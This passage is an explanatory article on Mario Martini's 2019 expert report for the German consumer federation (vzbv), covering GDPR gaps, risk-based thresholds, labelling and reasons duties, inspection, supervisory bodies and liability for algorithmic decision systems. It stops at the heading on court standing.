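# Mario Martini's 2019 report to the German consumer federation on controlling algorithmic decisions

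## What is the report, and why did the consumer federation commission it?

*Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), in English "Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes", is a legal expert report by the German public law specialist Mario Martini. He wrote it for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations, and it is dated 1 May 2019. It covers decisions that software makes alone or prepares for a human. Martini sets out what duties the law should place on operators, the companies and public bodies that use such software for decisions about people. He also considers which authorities should check operators and how someone who suffers harm could prove it. The text runs to just under eighty pages before the bibliography.

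In 2019 Martini held a chair in administrative science and in constitutional, administrative and European law at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. He headed the digitalisation programme at the German Research Institute for Public Administration and sat on the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government and published its own opinion that October.

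### From a journal article to a commissioned report

Martini developed many of the report's ideas before the federation commissioned it. Martini (2017), in the article *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order") in the law journal JuristenZeitung, presented interim results of a research project on controlling algorithms in the Internet of Things, funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. He warned that companies with large stores of data could gain power over markets and public opinion, that people could not see how software reached its results, and that the results could discriminate. He arranged possible remedies along a timeline, from checks before a system goes into use to court action after it has done damage. The article briefly outlined several proposals that reappear in the 2019 report, including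 duties to label such software and to log its operations.

Most of the article's proposals applied only in fields that were "sensitive" for people's personality rights. According to a footnote, lawmakers would still have to decide which fields those were and where to set the threshold.

On 7 December 2017 the consumer federation (vzbv) published *Algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a discussion paper on algorithmic decision-making (ADM). The federation complained that many companies refused to explain how such decisions came about, often citing trade secrets. It wanted a state-backed control system, made up of several bodies, that could demand full disclosure of how an ADM system worked. It argued that trade secrets were no obstacle because inspectors would have a duty of confidentiality. As a precedent it cited high-frequency trading on stock exchanges, where firms already needed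 a permit, had to mark orders generated by an algorithm and had to let the exchange supervisor inspect the algorithm.

vzbv imagined the control system working in three steps. Inspectors would establish whether an ADM process was relevant to society, then examine it, then choose a measure, with a ban as the last resort. But the federation had no finished test for relevance and none for choosing between measures. It offered only candidates for the relevance test, such as the operator's economic and political power, the number of people affected and how far consumers depended on the good or service in question.

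In 2018 the consumer federation (vzbv) commissioned two expert reports, one from Martini on the law and one from the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. Krafft and Zweig's report, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Transparency and comprehensibility of algorithm-based decision processes"), appeared first, on 22 January 2019. It describes an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system as one that takes information about a person and computes a single number from it. The number can stand for a category, such as one of 39 no-claims classes in car insurance, or place the person on a scale, as the credit score of the German credit agency SCHUFA does.

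Their main argument is that nobody can judge the danger of such a system by looking at the software alone. They illustrate this with airline seating. In a passenger survey, 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, against a general average of 18 per cent. For each passenger the harm looks slight. A study by the Royal Aeronautical Society, however, found that separated families may move towards each other in an evacuation, against the flow to the exits, and slow everyone's escape. Krafft and Zweig call an analysis that takes in this social setting "socio-informatic". They use a risk matrix to sort systems into five classes:

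- class 0: no technical requirements
- class 1: constant monitoring from outside, with the system treated as a black box
- class 2: a check of the goals the system pursues
- class 3: only systems whose workings people can follow
- class 4: no ADM systems at all

A shop's clothing recommendations need little control on this view, since a customer who gets bad ones notices quickly and can go elsewhere.

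Martini's task was to turn graded control of this kind into law. While he worked on the report, he also published a book, *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019), on the basic questions of regulating artificial intelligence. He says that the report builds on the article and the book, above all in its part on regulatory instruments, and incorporates material from them directly (p. 6). He keeps the references short and sends readers to the book for the rest. Many footnotes therefore cite Martini himself, and readers who want to test a particular legal claim will often have to look up the fuller argument elsewhere. He takes up the question that both he and the federation had left open in 2017 in the long part on regulatory thresholds (pp. 41–67).

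The federation (vzbv) used the report in its position paper *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), which came out on 2 May, one day after the date on Martini's title page. The position paper lists his report under 2018, so the federation had probably been working from an earlier version.

### Opaque systems and inherited bias

Martini starts from the observation that algorithmic decision processes are in part a black box, for two reasons (pp. 6–7). The first is technical. In deep learning with artificial neural networks, the system derives its way of deciding from data, and an outsider can hardly reconstruct how it arrived at a result. Martini had written in his 2017 article that even the creators of a neural network can often say only that it reached a decision, not why. Reading the program code does not help much either, because the code does not contain the patterns the network has learned.

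The other reason is legal. When a company owns the software, trade secret protection usually keeps outsiders from seeing the code, even in serious cases. Martini points out in a footnote (p. 7) that publishing the code would not be enough. Few people can read a complex program well enough to test it, and each application adds its own configuration to the published parts. The average consumer would still depend on an expert body to check it.

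Opacity matters more because the results can be wrong or unfair. Martini argues that software, despite its air of objectivity, carries over the attitudes of its makers and the prejudices in its training data (pp. 7 and 23). In his hypothetical example from staff appraisal, a learning system finds that hours worked are a good predictor of the rating "excellent" and begins to sort employees by them. This indirectly puts women at a disadvantage, even though nobody told the system to consider sex, because women work part-time far more often than men to care for their families. Similarly, a program that picks promising pupils for special support may mark down a child whose speech resembles that of earlier pupils who did less well.

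Both examples rest on a point Martini had made in the article, that such systems find correlations rather than causes and apply a group's probabilities to an individual. He wrote that a person living in the Berlin district of Neukölln must expect worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg. These cases show how the mechanism works, but Martini does not estimate how often it does damage.

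If SCHUFA rates someone as a poor credit risk, Martini writes, it becomes very difficult or impossible for that person to open a bank account, rent a flat or get a mobile phone contract (pp. 48–49). The rating may be wrong because it rests on false data or mistaken assumptions in the model, or because the software confused the person with a namesake.

Martini had argued in 2017 against leaving consumers to protect themselves. People say they value their privacy, but they do not read pages of consent forms, and when they weigh the effort against the usefulness of a service, they generally choose convenience. He concluded that the law should treat data protection more as a collective good, with the state checking what individuals cannot.

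### What the GDPR already required

The main law on the subject in 2019 was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2016 and applied since May 2018. Four groups of its rules matter for Martini's argument.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Martini wrote in the article that the idea is to keep software from reducing human beings to mere objects of its decisions. The rule has wide exceptions, for instance where the person consents or a contract requires the automated decision. In those cases the operator must provide safeguards, and the person can give their point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

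Articles 13 and 14 require an operator that uses fully automated decision-making to tell people so. At least where profiling is involved, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, the operator must also give them meaningful information about the logic of the processing and its intended consequences (p. 9 of the report).

Under Article 15, people can request the same information about automated decisions, along with a free copy of their personal data. Martini stresses how far this right of access falls short (p. 14). It covers in principle the data that went into the processing, but does not fully cover the results. Someone can therefore check whether their address is correct without learning that a profiling program has classified them as "emotionally stable" or "conservative". Trade secrets and the rights of others limit access further.

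Article 35 of the GDPR obliges operators to carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of possible harm, before they begin high-risk processing. On Martini's narrow reading (p. 17), an operator must consider risks to all of a person's rights and freedoms when deciding whether it needs an assessment, but the assessment itself has to cover only the consequences for the protection of personal data. The operator need not necessarily examine whether its system could cost people money or injure them. The GDPR also did not oblige anyone to publish the result, as Martini had noted in 2017.

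### The clerk and the credit score

Martini's main concern about these rules is their limited reach. The special duties to inform in Articles 13 and 14 refer to Article 22, which covers only decisions made without decisive human influence. Neither the duties nor Article 22 therefore apply to software that merely prepares or supports a human decision. He calls this a noticeable regulatory gap (p. 10). Since most algorithmic decision processes only support human decisions, Article 22 leaves most of the problem unsolved (p. 20).

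When someone applies for a loan, for example, a credit agency may compute a score and pass it to the bank. Martini argued in the article that this score only prepares a decision. Article 22 applies if the bank's software refuses the loan by itself based on the score, but not if a clerk looks at the score, considers the applicant's circumstances and then refuses. In the clerk's case, the bank has no special duty to tell the applicant that an algorithm has evaluated them or to explain its logic, even if the score strongly influenced the clerk. The applicant keeps the ordinary rights, including the right to a copy of their data.

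The clerk who simply signs falls between these two cases. The federation (vzbv) uses credit scoring as its leading example in *Algorithmic Decision Making for the Benefit of Consumers* (2019), the English summary of its position, and remarks that the bank employee's final decision "is often only a formality". On Martini's reading, Article 22 still applies to a decision when the signature is purely formal (pp. 10 and 20), so it would already cover the federation's example, at least in principle. But applicants' rights depend on how much thought the clerk gave the matter, which they cannot see.

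Martini notes that lawmakers set the threshold differently for algorithmic trading in financial instruments, where firms bear the special duties even if their system only determines that a human should do limited further processing of an order (p. 10). He finds the gap in the GDPR hardest to defend where people have no choice about being evaluated, and mentions Austria's plan to use scoring software when job centres decide on support for the unemployed.

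### A toolbox

To address this gap, Martini proposes a set of separate instruments and asks the legislature to match each duty to the danger of a particular application. He concedes that a uniform solution would be comparatively easy to put into practice, but says the uses of algorithms differ too much between sectors for one rule to fit them all (p. 7). He adds in a footnote that he does not want lawmakers to enact all the instruments together, and describes them as a toolbox (*Baukasten*) from which they can take what suits the case (p. 8).

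Martini writes that each additional rule should be drafted with its bureaucratic burden in mind, especially the burden on small and medium-sized companies and non-profit associations, and should impose no more than is necessary. He sees it as essentially a question for society and politics how the instruments should fit together and whom they should bind.

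## Which systems would be regulated, and what would people be told?

Martini warns that the cost of regulation can make networked or learning systems uneconomic to use (p. 42). He therefore wants each duty on operators to apply only from a certain level of danger, and he begins with the thresholds that other laws already use (pp. 43–46).

### Why simple thresholds fail

The GDPR generally exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a register of their data processing. A company's staff numbers roughly indicate how much paperwork it can handle, but not how many people its software evaluates or how sensitive the data are.

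German merger control uses a turnover threshold of 500 million euros. Turnover indicates how far a product has spread in its market, though less reliably for digital services that users get in exchange for their data. It is also a poor measure of the danger to individuals. Martini cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, as proof that a company can threaten the privacy of a whole population without earning billions. He would use turnover mainly to exempt small firms.

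Martini considers the number of people affected more useful. France, for example, requires online platforms with more than five million visitors a month to draw up and publish codes of good practice. But this number does not show how badly each person could be harmed. A calculator app used by millions poses no danger in itself to their personality rights, while a model of robot that works alongside people and transports chemicals may be far more dangerous even if only 80 exist (pp. 45–46).

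Martini concludes that the main measure should be fundamental-rights sensitivity (*Grundrechtssensibilität*), meaning how deeply an application can affect people's fundamental rights. The deeper the effect, the more the state may restrict the operator's own rights to property and to run a business. He borrows one test from a Federal Constitutional Court decision on football stadium bans. The court held that a private body can in exceptional cases owe people equal treatment when it has the power to shut them out of important parts of social life. He argues that the largest credit agencies have such power, as does recruitment software like HireVue's if it largely controls who gets a job in some sector. The case for regulation is weaker where consumers have plenty of equivalent alternatives. He admits that neither an operator nor an authority could apply this test with legal certainty, so it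 cannot serve as the only threshold (pp. 48–49).

### From sectors to ratings

Martini proposes combining a list of risky sectors with a general assessment of risk. The list has ten entries (pp. 50–51), including health apps and care robots; scoring by credit agencies; essential insurance such as health and car liability cover; the selection and monitoring of employees; facial recognition and voice assistants; and software that the state uses to make or prepare decisions.

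The general assessment follows a standard formula (p. 52):

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

Severity depends on the type of harm and its extent. Discrimination weighs heavily, as does damage that is hard to undo, such as identity theft or a ruined reputation. Extent covers the number of people affected, the duration and frequency of the processing, and whether it affects rights besides data protection, above all life and health. Under this formula, the robots differ from the calculator app because a chemical accident may be unlikely but could kill someone.

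Martini suggests that an authority could give each of the two factors a value, combine them and compare the result with a threshold set in law (p. 54). He accepts that the assessment must include value judgements (p. 53), and he proposes no scale. It is hard to see how a scale could weigh a hundred wrongly refused loans against one broken arm, so the formula is mainly a guide to what officials should consider.

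The actual grading has two stages (pp. 65–67). Lawmakers would first exempt applications with too little effect on fundamental rights to need extra control. For the rest, a state body would estimate the risk of each typical use, such as scoring or data mining, and rate its sensitivity as high, considerable or low. In the second stage, the operator of a particular system could obtain a lower rating by taking precautions:

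- anonymising much of the data, or at least pseudonymising it by replacing names with codes
- using synthetic data, which a computer generates, in place of real personal data
- encrypting certain data strongly
- leaving out especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or applying differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to hide individual entries

The operator would have to show that its system deserves the lower rating, and the supervisory authority would have to confirm it. Companies that rated their systems too low, deliberately or through gross negligence, would face penalties.

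Most of these precautions protect data and do less for the people affected by a decision. If a credit agency stores its files under code numbers, a leak does less damage, but an applicant with a wrong score still does not get the flat. Martini allows a downgrade only where the precaution considerably reduces the effect on fundamental rights, so an authority could refuse one in such a case, but only if it considered more than data protection.

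A high rating could require the operator to undergo certification or an external audit, give the authorities permanent technical access to the system, and give people reasons for decisions. With a low rating, the operator might not have to publish an impact assessment, keep logs or provide that access. Martini tests his instruments on eleven examples, from household robots to autonomous vehicles, in a table at the end of the report (pp. 77–79). He calls these ratings provisional and says they illustrate a method more than a finished classification.

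### Who may write the lists

Martini says that the German constitution, the Basic Law, does not allow an expert commission to decide which applications fall under which rules, even though technology changes faster than statutes (pp. 57–60). Under Article 80, parliament can authorise the executive to issue regulations, but the statute must define their content, purpose and extent. The executive can pass this power on only to other state bodies, because everyone who makes binding rules must derive their authority from the voters through an unbroken chain, and private experts do not. For the same reason, a statute cannot refer to a private technical standard "as amended from time to time", since the private body could then change the law by itself. It can refer to one fixed version, because parliament then knows what it is adopting.

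A commission of lawyers, engineers, ethicists and economists could still propose which sectors to exempt, and parliament could require the government to consult it. Germany's Minimum Wage Commission, made up of employers and unions, already has a similar right to make proposals. The government would then issue the list as a regulation, much as it does with the list of industrial plants that need an emissions permit.

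This constitutional argument applies only where Germany may still legislate. The GDPR largely prevents member states from adding their own data protection duties, so Martini expects the EU to write the lists for the information duties, perhaps in an annex to the GDPR (pp. 70–71). Germany would keep more freedom in fields such as the approval of medical software and care robots (pp. 73–74).

### Labels and information

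Martini had argued in 2017 that people cannot defend themselves against an algorithmic decision unless they know about it. In the 2019 report he proposes a duty to label all software that is sensitive with regard to fundamental rights, including software that only prepares a human decision. The operator would also have to explain the logic, reach and intended effects of the processing. A bank that lends on the basis of a credit score would have to tell applicants so, and a social network would have to tell users that it sorts them into personality types (p. 10).

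Martini would require operators to use easily understood symbols in the label, so that people don't click it away like another privacy notice. The GDPR permits standard icons but does not require them. He also suggests a traffic-light scale showing how sensitive an application is, similar to energy labels and restaurant hygiene ratings (p. 11).

The comparison with energy labels is not quite right. An energy label helps a buyer choose the better of two fridges. A loan applicant who saw a light for "high sensitivity" would learn that much is at stake, but not whether the scoring is any good, and two rival credit agencies might well show the same colour. The scale would help people compare products only if it also reflected the operators' precautions.

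In a 2018 expert report for the federal government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, Erich Schweighofer, Christoph Sorge and their co-authors supported extending the labelling and information duties beyond fully automated decisions, but criticised how the law would settle what a label must contain. Martini records both positions in footnotes (pp. 10–11) without answering the criticism. His draft clause requires a notice that an algorithmic evaluation is taking place and "meaningful information" about its logic. It does not specify the design of the symbols or the steps of the scale.

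In *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* ("What does the GDPR do for automated decision systems?"), a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, Dreyer and Schulz (2018) found it unclear what the GDPR means by the "logic involved". Martini's draft reuses this wording, so it has the same uncertainty, but for a much larger number of systems. Dreyer and Schulz also noted that the information can go only so deep because it has to suit an average user, and they warned that telling people more does not automatically protect their rights better in practice.

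### Reasons for individual decisions

General information about a system does not tell an applicant why it rejected them. The foreword to the study by Dreyer and Schulz describes Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder who applied for temporary jobs in shops. Several companies turned him down without an interview despite excellent references. He learned only from a friend who worked at one of them that a psychological test in the online application had screened him out.

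Martini argues that the GDPR contains no general duty to give reasons for a particular result (p. 12). Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but recitals help interpret a law and are not binding. He also reads the passage as covering only people who have already put their own point of view to the operator. He wrote this in 2019, before the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation.

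Martini recommends a duty to give reasons both for fully automated decisions and for those in which software assists a human. The reasons should let the person understand the basis of the decision and, if necessary, contest it. He would limit this duty (pp. 12–13) because extracting reasons from a machine-learning system was still extremely difficult technically, and because private law generally lets people choose their contractual partners without explaining themselves. Even Germany's General Equal Treatment Act does not strictly require private parties to justify their decisions, whereas public authorities generally have to give reasons for theirs.

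An exception for algorithms therefore needs a justification. Martini's is that they make different mistakes from humans, sometimes surprising ones, because they can find correlations but not causes. He considers a duty to give reasons appropriate where such an error occurs and the decision seriously affects someone's fundamental rights. Taken literally, this is circular, since applicants would need the reasons to find out whether an error had occurred. The duty works better if the law applies it to whole types of system, as his grading does for those with a high rating.

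Operators would not have to reveal trade secrets (especially source code) or personal data about the other people the software compared the applicant with.

### Published impact assessments

Martini also wants a broader impact assessment. Before putting sensitive software on the market, an operator would have to examine possible harm to people's health, property and finances as well as to their data (pp. 17–18). It would then publish the main results on its website and update them with each new assessment. A public register could collect these documents, within the limits of trade secrecy, as registers already do for risk analyses of medicines.

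Martini decided against limiting publication to the riskiest cases, in which the GDPR already requires the operator to consult the supervisory authority. The limit would have spared smaller companies some work, but he thought the public should be able to learn about the risks of a service before it leads the market (p. 72).

The operator would still be writing about its own product. Publication would let researchers and consumer groups notice what the operator had left out, but they could not check its figures without access to the system.

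### A right to reasonable inferences?

None of these duties would let people dispute what the software concluded about them. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) proposed a new right for this purpose in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that worries about algorithms are often really about the inferences, or conclusions, that software draws from data and that people cannot "predict, understand, or refute". They mention that Facebook may be able to infer its users' sexual orientation, political opinions and even imminent suicide attempts. Other companies have used Facebook data to decide who is eligible for a loan.

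The proposed right has two parts. Before drawing inferences, the operator would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or the type of decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, people could challenge an inference as unreasonable. The proposal is aimed at inferences that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions.

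Martini sees a gap in existing law. As he reads the GDPR, its right to correct false data covers facts that others can check, and gives people no right to see or correct a rating in a profile. The right to deletion can cover such a rating, but it helps only if the person acts before the operator makes its decision (p. 14). He agrees that the law should cover conclusions as well as data. For example, an online platform might conclude from slow mouse movements that a customer is dissatisfied, when the customer is actually tired or has an old computer (p. 15).

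He nevertheless rejects an individual right that people could enforce in court (pp. 16–17). He argues that German law protects how people present themselves but gives them no right to be seen in a particular way. A rating is a value judgement, which courts cannot test for truth. Courts order people to stop repeating damaging opinions, but not to retract them. An enforceable right would also interfere with the operator's trade secrets and its freedom to decide. Finally, he thinks a supervisory authority is better placed to examine a model because it has the expertise and can look beyond the single case.

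The first two arguments work better against a right to a favourable rating than against the actual proposal. Wachter and Mittelstadt ask the operator to defend its data and methods, not to rate anyone favourably. Not all inferences are opinions, either. Whether someone is "conservative" may be a matter of judgement, but a prediction that a borrower will default turns out true or false, and one can measure how often a model is wrong. Martini's point about expertise is stronger, because a single rejected applicant has neither the data nor the training to show that a scoring model is unsound.

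### The statistical validity rule

Martini wants the law to set standards for the models themselves and the authorities to enforce them (pp. 19–22). He sees some appeal, for consumer protection, in extending the prohibition in Article 22 to decisions that rest "predominantly" on automated processing, but finds a ban too crude. He proposes instead that operators use only factors that are demonstrably relevant to the decision and legally permitted. They would have to prove a statistically valid connection between the input data and the result they want to predict. The rule would also cover the weight of each factor and the assumptions behind the calculation. Requirements would be stricter for decisions that could do more harm. The results of a good model should also come with a measure of their uncertainty.

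German law already required a valid method for scoring, but lawmakers had not defined one, and Martini considered the provision incompatible with the GDPR. He therefore asks the EU to adopt a binding rule for all profiling. It could build on recital 71 of the GDPR, which refers to appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, and should apply even when a human makes the final decision (pp. 72–73). More detailed rules would specify the methods and the labels operators may not give people, either because the evidence is too weak or because the labels violate personality rights.

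Such a rule could stop a lender from using a factor that has nothing to do with repayment. It does much less for someone whom a valid model classifies wrongly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people with a certain profile fail to repay their loans, compared with 5 out of 100 other borrowers. A bank that rejects everyone with the profile turns away 80 people out of 100 who would have repaid, but an inspector who checks the statistics will find nothing wrong, because the profile does predict default.

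The Berlin example from Martini's earlier article raises the same difficulty. If defaults are more common in Neukölln than in Charlottenburg, a person's address is statistically relevant. Only the other half of the rule, which requires legal permission, could keep it out of the model, and lawmakers would first have to prohibit its use. Similarly, if working hours predict good appraisals, the law on sex discrimination would have to rule out using them.

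Stricter requirements for important decisions should reduce such errors, and a stated margin of uncertainty might lead a bank clerk to look more closely. Reasons for the decision would show the applicant which factors counted against them. If one of the facts was false, they could have it corrected. If all the facts were true and a clerk made the final decision, Martini's proposals would give them no right to have the score itself reconsidered. The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would at least let them challenge the score, although the operator could reply that its method was statistically reliable.

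## Who would check the systems, and who would answer for harm?

A duty to use statistically sound models achieves little if nobody tests them. Martini expects operators to check their own systems for as long as they use them, and wants authorities to be able to verify the results. He also proposes changes to liability and court procedure for people harmed by a system.

### What operators would have to do

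Under German emissions law, the operator of an industrial plant has duties that continue while the plant is running. Martini wants similar duties for anyone who uses learning software in sensitive fields (pp. 22–23). Operators would test a system's results before putting it into use and keep checking afterwards that the results comply with the law, especially the bans on discrimination. He leaves wider social and economic effects out of this check because they would quickly overload it.

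Since much discrimination comes from the training data, operators would also have to select and monitor these data carefully (p. 25). Martini mentions standardised data sets as one option and tying certain key data to their original context as another.

The GDPR does not require operators to run a risk management system, and Martini considers this a gap (pp. 25–26). Such a system would identify what has actually gone wrong and respond to it, for example by sending a suspicious automated decision to a human for review, whereas an impact assessment covers only risks foreseen in advance.

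Operators above a certain size and level of sensitivity would have to name a risk manager responsible for this system. The risk manager would need to know enough statistics, mathematics and computer science to judge the risks, and could be personally liable in some cases. Martini compares the role to that of an insurance company's actuary. The risk manager would look for errors, report them within the company and press for them to be fixed. For less sensitive systems, operators could appoint a risk manager voluntarily and get lighter supervision if the risk manager's work showed that they were meeting their duties.

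Martini also considers requiring operators to publish information about risks that have occurred or that they have averted, because a risk manager who reports only to colleagues does not help the public much (pp. 26–27). The GDPR requires operators to notify the people affected only when a data breach is likely to put them at high risk.

### A cautious extension of the equal treatment act

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and age, but only in work, education, social benefits and everyday mass transactions. The simplest reform would extend the act's list of areas to include all unequal treatment that results from algorithmic evaluation. Martini had suggested this in his 2017 article.

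Martini is more careful in the report, because some people have abused the act to collect compensation (p. 24). Lawmakers could instead add only particularly sensitive fields, such as consumer contracts made on the basis of a score, or individual risky techniques such as facial recognition. Germany could do this without waiting for the EU, since its anti-discrimination directives allow member states some rules of their own (p. 73).

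Either version would extend the act to more areas, but would not add to its list of protected characteristics. A borrower who gets worse terms because of an address in Neukölln could rely on the act only if the address stood in for a listed characteristic, such as ethnic origin.

### Approval before use

The strictest control would be an official approval procedure that software must pass before use. In 2017 Martini called this an "Algorithmen-TÜV", after the organisations that inspect German cars. Inspectors would examine the program code and the data, and check whether a learning system's training met set standards.

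He rejects such a procedure as a general rule because it would burden companies with paperwork and slow down useful products (Martini, p. 19). He considers it appropriate in three situations:

- public authorities use the software to examine claims and allocate benefits, such as university places, welfare payments or subsidies
- the software could seriously harm people's fundamental rights, especially their health, as a care robot could
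- the software could considerably affect elections or the formation of public opinion

The article had gone further on the first point and made prior checks compulsory in principle for all software that authorities use.

Five of the eleven examples in Martini's table of sample cases (pp. 77–79) would in principle need approval: facial recognition, predictive policing and similar state uses, medical applications, care robots and autonomous vehicles. Software that selects job applicants would not need it, although he compares its power over people with that of a credit score (p. 49).

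Approval also has a technical limit, as Martini had explained in 2017. Complex software changes through updates and, if it learns, through use, so a system may decide differently after it has passed inspection.

### Inspection during use

For most systems, then, the main safeguard would be official inspection while they are running (pp. 27–30). One tool is what Martini calls control algorithms, which are programs that search a system's decisions for anomalies, especially signs of discrimination. They work out which factors weigh most heavily and whether the system decides as its operator claims.

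A system's results alone often don't show whether it is lawful. Martini therefore wants authorities to be able to examine the source code, learning mechanisms and underlying data too. He suggests as a model the broad powers of investigation that the GDPR already gives data protection authorities. To protect trade secrets, a court could examine sensitive material *in camera*, without showing it to the other side.

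The authorities would also get a test interface giving them technical access to the system the operator is currently using. Operators would have to build this interface and keep it available at all times. Without it, inspectors might examine an old version of the system or a copy that behaves differently.

Martini considers this particularly important for credit agencies. It is hard to prove from outside that a scoring formula systematically disadvantages a group. The OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people to donate their credit data so that researchers could study SCHUFA's scoring. Even this large collection was too small and not diverse enough, which limited what the researchers could learn (p. 29).

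Inspectors and courts also need to know what a system did in the past, so operators would have to log the workings of software that could cause lasting damage (p. 30). Martini had warned in 2017 that full logs can be extremely costly for networked or learning systems. In the report he offers a milder alternative, which would let operators outside highly sensitive fields decide for themselves how much to log. If someone sued an operator with evidence of unlawful processing, the operator would have to prove that the system had complied with the law, and would lose if its logs were too thin to show this. A company that expects large claims would have a good reason to keep detailed records.

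### Why consumer associations would not get access

Martini decides against opening the test interface to consumer associations, though he finds the idea attractive at first sight (pp. 29–30). In-depth tests could reveal a company's most valuable secrets and so restrict its rights too severely. In extreme cases, they could make the system slow or unstable. A single odd result may also be a false alarm, and there were no common legal and technical standards for tests.

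Instead, authorised associations could compel the authority to carry out a test. He compares this to the German procedure by which crime victims can ask a court to order a prosecution. The association would have to present signs of an unlawful practice and show that it could not properly use its right to sue without the test.

Martini's concern about trade secrets is a stronger objection to giving associations direct access than his concerns about system stability and testing standards, since an association may be in public conflict with the company whose model it is examining. He suggests in a footnote that limiting the number of tests could protect the system's stability, and testing standards would help authorities as much as associations.

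Under this solution, however, the associations would need evidence before they could get a test, and Martini himself explains how hard it is to collect evidence from outside. They could not design the test or repeat it with different data, and the proposal does not specify how much of the result they would see. Their right would be useful only if authorities and courts accepted fairly weak evidence at the start, such as a pattern in a few hundred donated credit reports.

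### One authority or a support unit?

In 2019 many bodies shared the supervision of algorithms in Germany. They included the Federal Cartel Office, the financial regulator BaFin, the media authorities of the federal states, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the data protection authorities.

Martini sees a good case for putting a single authority in charge (p. 31). It could quickly build up scarce technical expertise and concentrate it in one place. Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors proposed an "agency for ADM systems" in their 2018 report, with a project-based arrangement as an alternative.

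Martini has three objections (pp. 31–32). One is that the subject spans several fields of law, and each requires specialist knowledge. Data protection authorities know little about equal treatment law, and the Anti-Discrimination Agency doesn't know data protection in depth. BaFin may have the most experience inspecting algorithms, but its task is to protect trading systems, not people's privacy.

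Federalism is another obstacle, because under the Basic Law the states generally carry out federal laws, and the federal government has no power over the enforcement of state laws. The GDPR requires every member state to maintain independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not unilaterally transfer their duties to a new body.

The constitutional objection is weaker for private companies than for public bodies. Martini concedes in a footnote (p. 32) that the federal government could use its power over economic law to have the Federal Data Protection Commissioner supervise these companies. One body would then oversee data protection at credit agencies, insurers and online platforms, though it would not be a general algorithm authority.

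Martini's own proposal is a federal support unit (pp. 32–33 and 75). It would employ technical experts, examine complex software and pass its findings to the existing authorities, which would keep their legal powers. It could also turn legal requirements into technical standards and send teams of specialists to help with individual inspections. He names Germany's national metrology institute (PTB) and the Federal Office for Information Security as models. The federal government could set up the unit immediately, without a change to the GDPR.

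The proposals for a new authority and for a support unit may be closer than they look. Martini cites the proposal by Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors once as an example of a new authority (p. 31) and once as similar to his support unit (p. 33). The main difference is who decides to act. A support unit can show that a scoring model treats a group unfairly, but it cannot order the company to change the model. If the responsible authority is short of staff or does not think the case falls to it, the finding has no immediate consequence. Martini suggests that lawmakers could give the unit some powers of market and product surveillance, which would reduce this problem, but he does not say which ones.

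Martini also considers having a private company inspect algorithms, since it might recruit experts more easily (pp. 33–35). One model is the institute that assesses the benefits and costs of medicines for Germany's health system. But that institute mostly evaluates published studies, whereas an algorithm inspector would handle companies' secrets. He therefore recommends private bodies only for limited tasks, such as certain audits.

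### Audits and a code of conduct

Private inspectors already certify organic food, and the GDPR allows similar certificates for data protection. Martini doubts that checking software once, before use, is very effective when the software keeps changing (p. 39). He prefers audits throughout a system's life and cites the EU's eco-audit scheme, which involves private experts in official oversight.

Martini is sceptical about voluntary codes of ethics. Many have been vague, carried no penalties and largely repeated existing law (p. 40). He cites research on whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, affects programmers' ethical decisions, and sees little reason to expect much from such codes.

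His alternative follows the "comply or explain" rule for listed companies in Germany, which must state every year whether they comply with the Corporate Governance Code and give reasons where they don't. A commission drawn from consumer associations, civil society, software companies, public administration and academia would write an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex" (p. 41). Providers of sensitive software would publish an annual declaration on their websites, and the authorities could fine them if it was demonstrably false.

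The code would be a weak substitute for inspecting companies such as credit agencies. The fine would apply only to false statements, so an agency could declare that it does not follow a recommendation to test for indirect discrimination, give a reason and face no penalty under the code. Pressure to follow the recommendation would have to come from customers, but the people an agency scores are usually not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere.

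### Who has to prove what

Someone who claims damages must normally prove that the other side broke a duty, that it was at fault and that this caused the harm. A person who cannot look inside the software has little chance of doing so. Patients and buyers of faulty products face a similar problem, and German law already makes proof easier for them in certain cases. Martini proposes a comparable rule for sensitive software (pp. 36–37):

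1. The claimant presents facts that make it more likely than not that an impermissible factor went into the processing. The findings of a test can serve for this.
2. The court then presumes that the claim is justified.
3. The operator can rebut the presumption by producing logs, by proving that it supervised the system adequately or by casting doubt on the causal link in some other way.
4. If the operator fails, it is liable.

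Martini wrote in 2017 that companies might therefore have to disclose a good deal of internal material, including parts of the source code in closed proceedings, or else pay. In the table of sample cases, he makes proof easier in all eleven examples, even for household robots and film recommendations.

The claimant would not have to prove fault, but operators could defend themselves by showing that they had supervised the system properly. Under strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), they would not have this defence. German law imposes strict liability on car owners, for example, because driving is dangerous even when the driver does nothing wrong.

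Martini argues that software is not generally dangerous. He would impose strict liability only in especially sensitive fields, where people must fear severe and lasting damage to important interests, above all life and limb (p. 37). The table lists these as medical applications, care robots and autonomous vehicles. In the 2017 article, Martini also called for compulsory insurance, so that victims would not be left with a claim against a company unable to pay. The report's passage on strict liability does not repeat this.

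### Who could go to court

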